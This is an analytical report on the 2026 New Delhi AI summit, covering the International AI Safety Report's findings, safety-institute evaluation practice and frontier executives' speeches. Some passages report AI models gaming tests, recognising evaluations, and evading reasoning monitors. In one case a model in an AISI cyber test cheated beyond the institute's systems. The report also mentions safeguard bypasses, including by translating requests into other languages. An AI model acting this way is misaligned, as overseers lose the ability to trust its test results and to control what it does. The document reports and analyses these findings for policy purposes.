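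In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI introduces its May 2026 study of oversight, which drew on 25 expert interviews. The study warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

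One of their measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are of little use if the model doesn't need to write it out. Recent models were also better than older ones at evading monitors in simulated tests, although AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile.

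These results do not overturn the report's conclusion, because they concern people's ability to notice that an agent is misbehaving. An agent that escaped notice would still have to keep itself running while people tried to stop it. But sceptics gave monitoring as one of their main reasons for thinking that loss of control would not happen, and that reason is weaker now than when Bengio and colleagues described it.

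### Biological and chemical weapons

There is strong evidence that AI models have knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but little evidence about how much difference this makes in practice. By late 2025 the leading models matched or beat experts on many tests of this knowledge, including the virology test in which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of specialists. Bengio and colleagues say that models can also supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical skills that scientists normally learn only by working in a laboratory.

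To find out whether this would help an attacker, researchers run "uplift" studies. They give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do on a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Early studies found little or no effect. In a more recent one from Anthropic, a model without its usual safeguards gave substantial help. Both results are uncertain because the groups were small and may not have resembled real attackers, and because the models were soon obsolete. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund another study but had not reported the results when the Safety Report went to press.

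Companies have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high capability" models to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the models had reached that level. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind added protections when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning in its tests. These precautions are not evidence that a novice could have made a weapon using one of the models.

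Specialised biological models have received less attention from policymakers, though some of the report's most worrying figures are about them. Scientists use these AI tools to design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave. In one review, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, free for anyone to download. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Most of these tools also have valuable medical uses, which makes restricting them a hard decision.

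Experts still disagree about whether AI would mostly help beginners attempt attacks they could not have tried before or mostly save time for people who already have the training. Helping beginners would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Chemical weapons have had less study than biological ones, and developers sometimes withhold results on both because the details are sensitive.

The models in these studies are now old. OpenAI's o3 came well before GPT-6 Astra, so its score on the virology test is probably a minimum for what the best models of late 2026 could achieve. A higher score would not settle the argument over whether a model's advice is enough to get a beginner through the physical work. Some of the most useful defences do not depend on the answer. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

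### Cyberattacks

The report has better evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks than for the other two risks, because criminals and state-backed groups already carry them out. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that let less skilled people attempt attacks. Models are particularly good at finding flaws in software: in a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. (The chapter's summary adds that this placed the system among the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That ranking probably belongs to a different contest, since the competitors in DARPA's final all used AI systems to do the searching.)

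AI systems performed very unevenly at hacking in 2025. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students and then failed to solve any problems in a professional one. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple mistakes without help. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

It is also hard to say how much damage AI has added. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, according to one security company, but Bengio and colleagues think AI probably played a secondary part in such trends. Better detection can also make attacks appear more frequent. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The report leaves open which side gains more, but it notes that defenders have one disadvantage, because a hospital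 or power company needs assurance that an AI security tool is reliable before installing it, while an attacker can just try it.

The report was already behind events when it was discussed in New Delhi. Adam Beaumont, the director of AISI, said there that models' cyber abilities had developed very quickly "even in the last few weeks and months". He had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, but he worried most about these abilities being combined with more independent agents. By June, Singh and Ravindran were treating it as established that models could exploit flaws on their own. The report's judgement about the limits of autonomous attacks is now the least reliable of its judgements about misuse.

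### Whether tests and safeguards work

All of these findings depend on evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge were getting less reliable. Some of the problems are ordinary ones, in that a model may have seen the test questions during training, or a test may not measure what its designers intended. In one study, adjusting models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10–30 percentage points but hardly changed their scores on standard tests. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice.

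More troublingly, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and in some experiments they have behaved differently as a result. They also find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. Either could lead a developer to release a model without knowing about a dangerous ability, because the model's behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. This could happen even if the model had nothing like a human motive.

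Evaluators were still dealing with this in 2026. AISI had made a mistake in one of its cyber tests that made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and went as far as acting outside the institute's systems and setting off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no information. The incident shows how far a model may go when it cannot succeed honestly, and that ordinary security measures can catch it.

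Safeguards against misuse look somewhat better. In December 2025 the UK government announced that AISI's testers had needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, about 40 times longer than the few minutes needed for the previous generation. The testers still got past the protections of every system they examined. Several hours of expert work would put off a casual user, but probably not a determined group with the right skills.

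The International AI Safety Report 2026 therefore describes an approach called "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts. Many of these safeguards fail for models that anyone can download and run privately.

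### Bengio's appearances during summit week

Bengio presented or discussed the report on at least four occasions in New Delhi, two of them in the summit itself.

| Occasion | Date | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact | 18 February | Researchers, policymakers, technologists and industry leaders | Part of the official summit |
| Panel on AI safety "at the global level" | 20 February, 10:00–11:00 | Summit participants, who could ask questions | Session at the summit |
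| Event on the report at the Canadian Embassy | An evening that week | Guests at the embassy; Bengio spoke by video | Outside the summit venue |
| AI Safety Connect event | Summit week | More than 250 people from government, industry and universities | Separate programme |

DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* describes the symposium as a meeting about AI in science, government, industry and society. According to Aktagon's *Research Symposium on AI and Its Impact* (2026), Bengio presented "sobering findings" from the report there. Vaishnaw also gave a special address and, according to DQIndia, talked about the practical deployment of AI. The audience was well suited to the report, but this was a research gathering where governments took no decisions.

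The embassy event went less smoothly. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio was stuck at a roadblock for 45 minutes, changed his route so as not to miss a dinner with the prime minister, and gave his address over a blurry video link. The venue made sense because Canada is his home country and one of the countries that nominated a panel member. But an evening event at an embassy could reach only people who had come to hear about the report.

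Newswav's *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* reports that he spoke at the AI Safety Connect event as the report's chair. The audience was large for a side event, but it had come for a programme about AI safety, so the talk is weak evidence of how visible the subject was to everyone else in New Delhi.

The panel on 20 February was the report's closest contact with government. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* has a transcript. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland, a senior adviser to the report, moderated. The speakers were Bengio, Beaumont, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had also advised on the report. Teo was the only minister on the panel, although the session's title refers to "Ministers".

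Tiedrich asked Bengio which change since 2025 stood out most, and he chose agents. A person using a chatbot reads each answer and decides what to do with it, he said, but an agent may work alone for hours or days with passwords and internet access. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said. He was also uneasy about what happens when agents start to interact with one another, which he said researchers had not studied enough. Later he said that some AI systems had shown goals their makers did not want and had acted against their instructions. Bengio's account of how people might lose control was much more specific than Modi's advice to keep "the command in our own hands".

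Bengio also wanted the public and the press to stop waiting for an "AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level at everything. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands while remaining, as he put it, "extremely stupid in some ways". Governments therefore can't take a model's silly mistakes as reassurance about weapons or hacking, and officials need to know about each ability separately.

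Teo explained why a country that builds no frontier models should care. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, yet it could not run a busy airport without paying attention to how others build and maintain them. She also warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection. In the discussion of who should carry out evaluations, she argued that governments in her region should start with "near and present dangers": abusive AI-generated images, which nearly every policymaker she met was upset about, and cyberattacks. If the conversation seemed too theoretical, she said, her colleagues would lose interest before they had learned to cooperate.

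Teo is a minister who wants more work on safety, and her practical argument probably explains much about the summit. It works well for cyberattacks, because the tests and contacts that officials build for today's crimes would also help with a much larger attack. It works less well for biological weapons, because rules about labelling images or removing them from websites would give a government little of what it needs to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

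Nelson wanted a broader view for a different reason. She said the greatest danger to democracy came from many harms happening at once, including manipulation, lost jobs and people's declining control over their own decisions. She considered a wrong diagnosis by a medical system in some ways as important as a biological threat. She hoped the report would give politicians "stronger political spines". Bengio agreed about these wider social effects and added that they could also become catastrophic, but more slowly.

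When an audience member asked about national sovereignty over AI, Bengio said it required partnerships and international agreements, with some way to check that countries complied. Teo agreed that no country could manage with a self-contained AI industry. Kratsios, who was not on the panel, told the summit nearly the opposite that week.

*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, led with the speakers' warning that governments might not be ready for systems that act on their own. It also reported the panel's exchange on agents at length.

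None of these accounts describes the national leaders receiving or debating the report in their plenary session on 19 February, though some leaders may have mentioned it. The panel took place the next morning, and the Delhi Declaration was dated 19 February, so nothing said on the panel could have changed what the leaders said or agreed. The report still fared better than the first edition, which was presented in a back room in Paris, because in New Delhi it had a place in the programme and a minister talked about it.

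### Reservations about the report

Balaraman Ravindran, who led the Safe and Trusted AI working group for India and is a listed author of the report, told Singh that he preferred the previous edition. The 2025 edition was closer to his working group's concerns because it covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Bengio had already explained in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and because the UN's new scientific panel would cover AI's broader effects. This division of labour is reasonable if both bodies do their part. Ravindran has since joined the UN panel. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), and the American think tank Brookings notes that this report informed the Global Dialogue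 in Geneva that Guterres had announced. The Safety Report had no comparable meeting of governments to inform in New Delhi.

The narrower scope is a disadvantage for countries like India. A report about the most advanced models mostly covers products made by a few American and Chinese companies, and Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers know too little about how risks differ in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of those regions. An official there could accept every finding on biological weapons and still learn little about what is likely to go wrong at home. But a pathogen or an attack on widely used software could reach the country whether or not people there use AI.

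The standard of proof creates another difficulty. Bengio told the panel that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are "totally sure about", and that a group is better than an individual at catching claims that go too far. This standard protects the report from accusations of alarmism, which matters when a major government has refused to sign it. But it suits cyberattacks, where there are incidents to count, better than loss of control, where most of the evidence comes from laboratories and theory. A cautious group will tend to describe such a risk as unproven until quite late. The International AI Safety Report has tried to reduce the delay with two shorter updates between editions, and Nelson said its reporting was getting closer to real time.

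Bengio's own reservation was that a step was missing between the report's science and politicians' decisions. He suggested that scientists, economists and others set out several possible policies, including doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each, but without recommending one. Ministers would then know their options, though they would still have to choose between competing values and interests.

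## The meeting of the AI safety institute network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) connects public institutes that test AI models, and was already working on the testing problems that Bengio and colleagues described. Its members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. Some of them, such as Britain's AISI, test for the kinds of ability that ministers had singled out in Seoul, so the meeting was an obvious place for officials to discuss catastrophic risk.

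### From safety institutes to measurement

The Network grew out of the plan that governments announced at Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Before that first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of one AI model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents it as a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested that the institutes could also share information on risk thresholds and agree on what counts as an AI incident. When members later met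 in Vancouver, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described their purpose as advancing the science of AI safety.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They confirmed the new name, which omits "safety", and the United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives two main reasons for the "re-focus": the science of evaluation has to keep pace with the technology, and people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. Both are good reasons to work on measurement, but neither explains why the new name omits "safety". The press release uses that word only in the Network's old name and does not mention "risk".

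Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the network's change of name as part of a pattern. Britain's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A critic could reasonably see a retreat from safety. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives a milder interpretation, that the members are moving beyond a narrower concern with safety frameworks and want comparable ways to measure both capabilities and risks.

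The name alone is weak evidence for either view. A test of how well a model finds flaws in software can help a bank decide whether to buy the model and help a security agency decide how worried to be. AISI kept looking for ways around models' safeguards after changing its own name. Whether the members still work together on measuring dangerous abilities matters more, and their published work gives some indication of that.

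### India's position

India is not a member of the network, although it signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, described reports that India was setting up a safety institute. It would develop standards, identify risks, produce evaluation toolkits for Indian companies and share information with other countries. Two months later, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that India could use a place in the network to act as a bridge between developed and developing countries.

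India had announced the institute by the time of the summit. *India AI Impact Summit Day 4*, by the British technology trade association techUK, cites the institute and Britain's role as coordinator as evidence that both countries are committed to cooperating on AI safety. But the Network listed the same ten members in July 2026 as in December 2025.

Neither side appears to have explained this publicly. The institute was still being set up in February, so it may have had little testing experience to contribute. India may also prefer arrangements that it leads, like the Trusted AI Commons, or agreements with single countries. It held a first AI dialogue with Japan, a Network member, in April 2026, and a later joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI governance and safety among the priorities for further talks. A lack of frontier models is probably not the obstacle,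 since Kenya has none and is a member.

### What the members had agreed

On 13 February, three days before the summit opened, the Network published what its members had agreed in San Diego and what they had not. The list is in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Five of its eight points matter most for tests of dangerous capabilities:

- **Clear objectives.** Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they develop or run a test.
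- **Reproducibility.** They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- **Realistic elicitation.** Elicitation means adjusting the instructions and settings to bring out what a model can do. Depending on the purpose, evaluators may want its best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- **Uncertainty estimates.** A result should come with a range that reflects how far chance could have affected it.
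- **Languages and cultures.** Evaluators should consider testing in several languages, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

The other three points are about checking results for errors, reporting each evaluation separately and writing headline findings that policymakers can understand.

Companies made a pledge about multilingual evaluation at the summit largely for reasons of fairness, but such evaluation also matters for preventing severe misuse. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen in English but agrees in another language, an attacker can get around the refusal by translating the request.

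Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, so it is not surprising that ten governments could accept it. The open questions bore more directly on catastrophic risk. The members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. For a biological weapon, a risk model would set out the steps an attacker has to complete and identify the ones that AI might make easier. Without one, a high score on a biology test is weak evidence of danger. Participants correctly noted that some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. But the thresholds that ministers wanted in Seoul would be hard to set without some agreement on risk models.

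They also left open how much to publish about tests of dangerous capabilities, what to prioritise on a limited budget, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of just the model.

### How a test can mislead

A made-up example shows why elicitation and uncertainty matter. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help a beginner work out why a virology experiment failed. It writes 100 questions and decides that a score of 50% or more calls for stronger safeguards. The model scores 45%, and the institute reports that the model is below the danger level.

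The institute's 100 questions are only a sample of the problems an attacker might face, and it has ignored that a different 100 could have produced a different score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute for the Network, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score, roughly the range of scores to expect from similar sets of questions, is 74–89%. The same calculation for a score of 45% gives about 36–55%, so the institute cannot rule out that the model is over the line. With 400 questions and the same score, the range would shrink to about 40–50%, but virologists would have to write another 300 questions.

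Then someone reads the transcripts and finds that the model refused to answer 30 of the questions. The scoring software had counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The institute obtains a version of the model without safeguards, which answers 24 of those 30 correctly and does as well as before on the rest, raising the score to 69%.

This second error is more serious than the first, and an uncertainty estimate would not have revealed it. The original range of 36–55% accounts for the choice of questions but not for a mistake in how the institute ran the test, so the new score falls far outside it. Both scores can be useful, since the first shows roughly what an ordinary user would get and the second shows what someone who bypassed the safeguards could get. An official who saw only the first score could easily conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, when it had only refused to answer.

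### The meeting in New Delhi

UK AISI said in the same February announcement that members would use the New Delhi meeting to compare lessons, test their approaches on real-world uses of AI and agree on priorities for their next phase of work.

The American institute, CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, was more open about what it wanted from the talks. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, including those at the summit, and that it was taking part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In the statement, NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network but does not give either body's former name or use the word "safety" about AI.

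Governments routinely pursue their own interests in international talks, but few say so when announcing testing methods. The statement helps explain how the United States could reject global governance of AI in New Delhi and still belong to the Network, since a shared method for measuring a model does not oblige any country to act on the result. The other members also benefit from American participation because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. The statement suggests that the American government saw the Network as a way to spread its own standards, and NIST notes that the San Diego consensus already reflected much of CAISI's work. The statement does not show that CAISI tried to keep dangerous capabilities off the agenda.

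What happened at the meeting is unknown, as the members do not appear to have published a date, list of participants, agenda or results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), posted in July, refers to the February announcement and describes a later meeting in Seoul, but does not mention New Delhi. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a fairly detailed account of the summit's outcomes, does not mention a Network meeting either.

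The Network's members probably did meet, but the evidence is indirect and no public record confirms it. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* summarises a panel, apparently held during the summit, which concluded that the Network and similar collaborations were already shaping agreement on how to evaluate AI agents. Adam Beaumont, whose institute coordinates the Network, was in New Delhi that week to speak on the panel with Bengio.

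Other groups did publish something quickly. The council of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments working through the OECD, met in New Delhi on 20 February. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) names the ministers who chaired the meeting, identifies Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, and lists the projects discussed, including further analysis of AI agents. The two chairs came from Singapore and South Korea, both members of the Network.

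Readers of the summit coverage could also confuse this network with others. *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the Network of AI-for-Science Institutions, the research network mentioned in the Delhi Declaration. Research organisations launched a separate Global South network on AI safety and evaluation the same week.

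A closed meeting can help with this kind of work because officials can talk more freely about weaknesses in a particular model or test. But this one did almost nothing to make catastrophic risk more visible in New Delhi. Ministers and journalists at the summit could have learned from the February posts that the Network planned to meet, but not whether anyone there discussed biological weapons or loss of control. The members had intended to agree on priorities, but if they did, nobody outside the meeting could hold them to those priorities.

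### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of the Seoul meeting. The 20-page document is for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models made by others. It develops the points agreed in San Diego and draws heavily on a draft guide from NIST, so the American influence continued.

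The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers, often using another AI model. It mentions "the cyber misuse risk of an AI model" once, as an example of why someone might run a test. It does not discuss biological weapons or loss of control, and it leaves out most of the kinds of evaluation needed to study those dangers properly.

| Kind of evaluation left out | What it measures | Why it matters for catastrophic risk |
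|---|---|---|
| Agentic | How well an AI agent completes long tasks using tools | A system would need this ability to keep operating outside human control |
| Propensity | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | A capable model might or might not tend to evade oversight |
| Safeguard testing | Whether people can get around a model's protections | An attacker may need to do this to get dangerous help |
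| Human uplift | How much better people do a task with AI than without it | The model may know a great deal and still make little difference to a beginner |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | Some steps in making a weapon or attacking a network require such skill |

The guidance also does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance could help the institute in the virology example get a more accurate score, but not decide whether 69% was dangerous.

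The document has this scope because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, which are easy to repeat and apply in the same way to many models. It refers readers elsewhere for agentic evaluations and uplift studies, and the Network may cover the omitted subjects later. Individual institutes also do work that the document omits, as AISI does with safeguards. The guidance is therefore better evidence of where the members chose to begin together than of all their concerns.

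Much of its advice would still improve a test for severe misuse. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on or off and read transcripts for refusals and misunderstandings. They should also adjust the test on one set of questions and score the model on another. Otherwise they may keep rewriting their instructions until the model does well on those questions, which would exaggerate its ability. The guidance suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score.

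This is a problem for small tests. If the institute in the example kept back 25 of its 100 questions and the model answered 17 of them correctly, the score would be 68%, but the 95% range would run from about 48% to 83%. The institute would have avoided one error, but the range would be too wide to show whether the model had passed 50%. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Questions about weapons are slow and expensive for experts to write, so the problem is likely to be common.

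According to the guidance, automation can also distort a test by leading evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. In biology, that would favour written knowledge over practical laboratory skill.

The most relevant advice for loss of control concerns models that recognise a test and change their behaviour, one of the weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues had described. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any sign of this in a model's written output, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, which nobody yet has a good way to measure. This problem has probably become more important since July, because AISI later found that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

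Several members have written separate posts on the questions left open in February. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision their results will inform and try inexpensive tests first. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole AI systems. UK AISI says that the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, which would bring the guidance closer to addressing loss of control.

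The Canadian post on sharing information deals most directly with severe misuse. ISED argues for openness by default but would keep some tests private, including questions about how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators could publish how they built such a test without releasing its contents. They could pass sensitive findings, such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards, to the developer or to trusted government bodies such as the Network's members. The Trusted AI Commons has no restricted channel of this kind, and India, which is not a member of the Network, has no assured access to what the institutes share with one another.

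## What frontier companies said and pledged

The governments in New Delhi agreed to nothing that would restrict frontier AI, but the companies that build it could still have made their own pledges. Four of their leaders spoke on 19 February. Sundar Pichai of Google addressed world leaders at the opening ceremony, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave separate keynotes. According to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), the hall was more than half empty for the three keynotes because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

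The companies also came to do business. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, mentions a new Anthropic office in Bengaluru, a data-centre deal between OpenAI and the Indian firm TCS, and two Google funds of $30 million each. Executives trying to win over customers and a host government have little reason to dwell on catastrophic risk, so their speeches are better evidence of what they thought suited the occasion than of what they believed.

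### Amodei on autonomy and misuse

Amodei briefly named both of the risks this report covers. In one sentence of a 769-word keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he said he was concerned about the autonomous behaviour of AI models, "their potential for misuse by individuals and governments", and the loss of jobs. Most loss-of-control scenarios begin with autonomous behaviour, but he did not say what it might lead to or what kind of misuse he had in mind.

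He then offered to work with India on testing models for "safety and security risks", as national AI security institutes already do. This was the only proposal in the four speeches that could have led directly to someone checking a model for dangerous abilities. He named no Indian partner, kind of test or date. He was more definite about testing how well Anthropic's models work in Indian languages, naming two partner organisations and three subjects (farming, legal tasks and educational content).

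Amodei then said that he saw an even stronger opportunity to study AI's economic effects with India. He spent about 150 words on that and about 95 on the risks and the offer of testing. His one sentence on the risks more or less listed the chapters of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay he had published a month earlier, which discusses AI systems that turn against people, AI-assisted biological weapons and governments that use AI to seize power.

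OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says Amodei told the summit that there is a 10–25% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm without proper regulation. This claim needs care because the figure appears in neither the transcript of his keynote nor his remarks at that day's round table with Narendra Modi.

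Amodei had given the same range in a podcast interview in 2023, so the software that wrote the entry may have combined an old quotation with news of the speech. He could also have repeated it in an interview that week. Perrigo quotes him on the possibility of 25% annual economic growth in India, which is not in the keynote transcript, so Amodei clearly said some things in New Delhi that are missing from the transcript. But without a recording or a direct quotation, the percentage range should not count as something he told the summit.

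### Altman on pathogens and power

Altman said more than the others about misuse and regulation. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, though he admitted he could be wrong. He meant AI that could run a large company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists.

He argued that safety has to include society's resilience as well as technical work on the models. For example, he said very capable biological models will be open source and "could help people create new pathogens", so society needs a common plan to defend itself. None of the other three executives mentioned pathogens, and neither did Modi, Macron, Guterres or Kratsios in their speeches.

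The example was well chosen, because most of the top biological tools with high potential for misuse were already free to download, according to the Safety Report. It also suited OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed. Altman did not discuss whether those models could help an attacker, although OpenAI had been adding safeguards to them because it could not rule that out.

He was more worried about the concentration of power. If one company or country controlled the technology, he said, it "could lead to ruin". He preferred to spread control widely and accept that some things would go wrong rather than risk lasting totalitarian rule.

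This is a good argument when society can recover from the smaller failures, such as a wave of fraud. It is weaker for the danger in his own example. If a biological model is available to everyone, one of the failures could be a pandemic, and spreading control more widely increases the number of people who could start it.

A similar problem affects what Altman called iterative deployment, in which a company releases increasingly capable models so that people can get used to each one before the next. He said this had worked surprisingly well. It probably helps with problems that users notice and developers can fix, but a loss of control is by definition very hard or impossible to reverse, so nobody could rely on learning from the first case.

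On loss of control, Altman said only that OpenAI would still have to "solve difficult technical alignment challenges". He also thought people would probably need superintelligence to help them work out how to govern it fairly. That help would come too late for any rules needed before a company built it.

Altman called for regulation almost at the end of his speech. Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, put the call in its headline. In the transcript, he used it to qualify his argument for sharing power. He did not want to suggest that the world could do without regulation or safeguards, which "we obviously do urgently" need. The call and the proposal that followed took up about 58 words, or 4% of the speech.

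Altman proposed an international body something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. He wanted the AI body to coordinate between countries and respond quickly when circumstances change, but he did not mention inspections. Nor did he say whether it could stop a company from training or releasing a model, the power that would matter most to OpenAI. The idea had no obvious sponsor in New Delhi, where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI the next day.

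### Hassabis and Pichai

Hassabis made a bold forecast but was vague about the dangers. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people at all kinds of tasks, might arrive within five years. He expected it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Perrigo noted that a year earlier, Hassabis had estimated five to ten years.

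He recommended using the scientific method to find out what these systems can do and to build "good guardrails and monitoring systems". He also wanted governments, social scientists, artists and philosophers to join the discussion, and he hoped that summits would lead to international cooperation. He did not say what the guardrails should prevent. Monitoring is relevant to loss of control, but he mentioned it in one sentence of a speech mainly about scientific discovery, and he made no related request to governments or promise on behalf of Google DeepMind.

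He had been slightly more specific at the summit the day before. Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026) quotes him saying that the meeting came at a critical time because "more autonomous agentic AI systems" were appearing. He also said that today's models are more or less frozen after release, and that he would like future ones to keep learning. That would make them more useful but harder to evaluate, because a model could gain an ability or lose a safeguard after testing.

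Pichai had the most powerful audience and said the least about either risk. *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026) has a section on responsibility that covers access to computing power and the internet, training for workers, and a tool for checking whether content is authentic. A later sentence mentions governments' role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", but he did not identify the risks or suggest a rule. This seems to be a difference of emphasis within one company, since Google owns Google DeepMind and the two men spoke on the same day.

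### The round table with Modi

The executives could speak again that afternoon, when about 28 company leaders met the prime minister. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister chairing the discussion, opened by asking them to "economize with the comments". Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* records the meeting. Pichai said he hoped to work with the government on good frameworks for governing AI. Amodei mentioned addressing the risks, then moved on to economic statistics. Hassabis again compared AI to the Industrial Revolution.

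Nikesh Arora, the head of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, came closest to addressing loss of control. According to the summary of the meeting, he wanted governance, accountability and "kill-switches" for autonomous agents. The difficult cases for an off switch are agents that have already copied themselves elsewhere or have avoided giving anyone a reason to use it. Arora's company sells security products and does not build frontier models, so he could not promise such a switch on behalf of the companies that do.

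Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, also talked about an off switch in his keynote. Nolan reports that Mensch wanted every government and hospital to control the "turn-on and turn-off button" for its own AI, so that a foreign supplier could not cut it off. His concern was dependence on other companies, not runaway AI.

### The New Delhi commitments

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on the morning of 19 February. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) lists his slot immediately after Amodei's. The commitments are two voluntary pledges, one about data on how people use AI and one about testing AI in more languages. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) gives the details.

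Under the usage-data pledge, companies will publish statistics on how people use their systems for economic purposes. They will remove information that identifies users, combine the records of many users and sort them into categories. A government might learn, for example, what share of use in its country is for programming or schoolwork. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international project. They have until the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, to do so.

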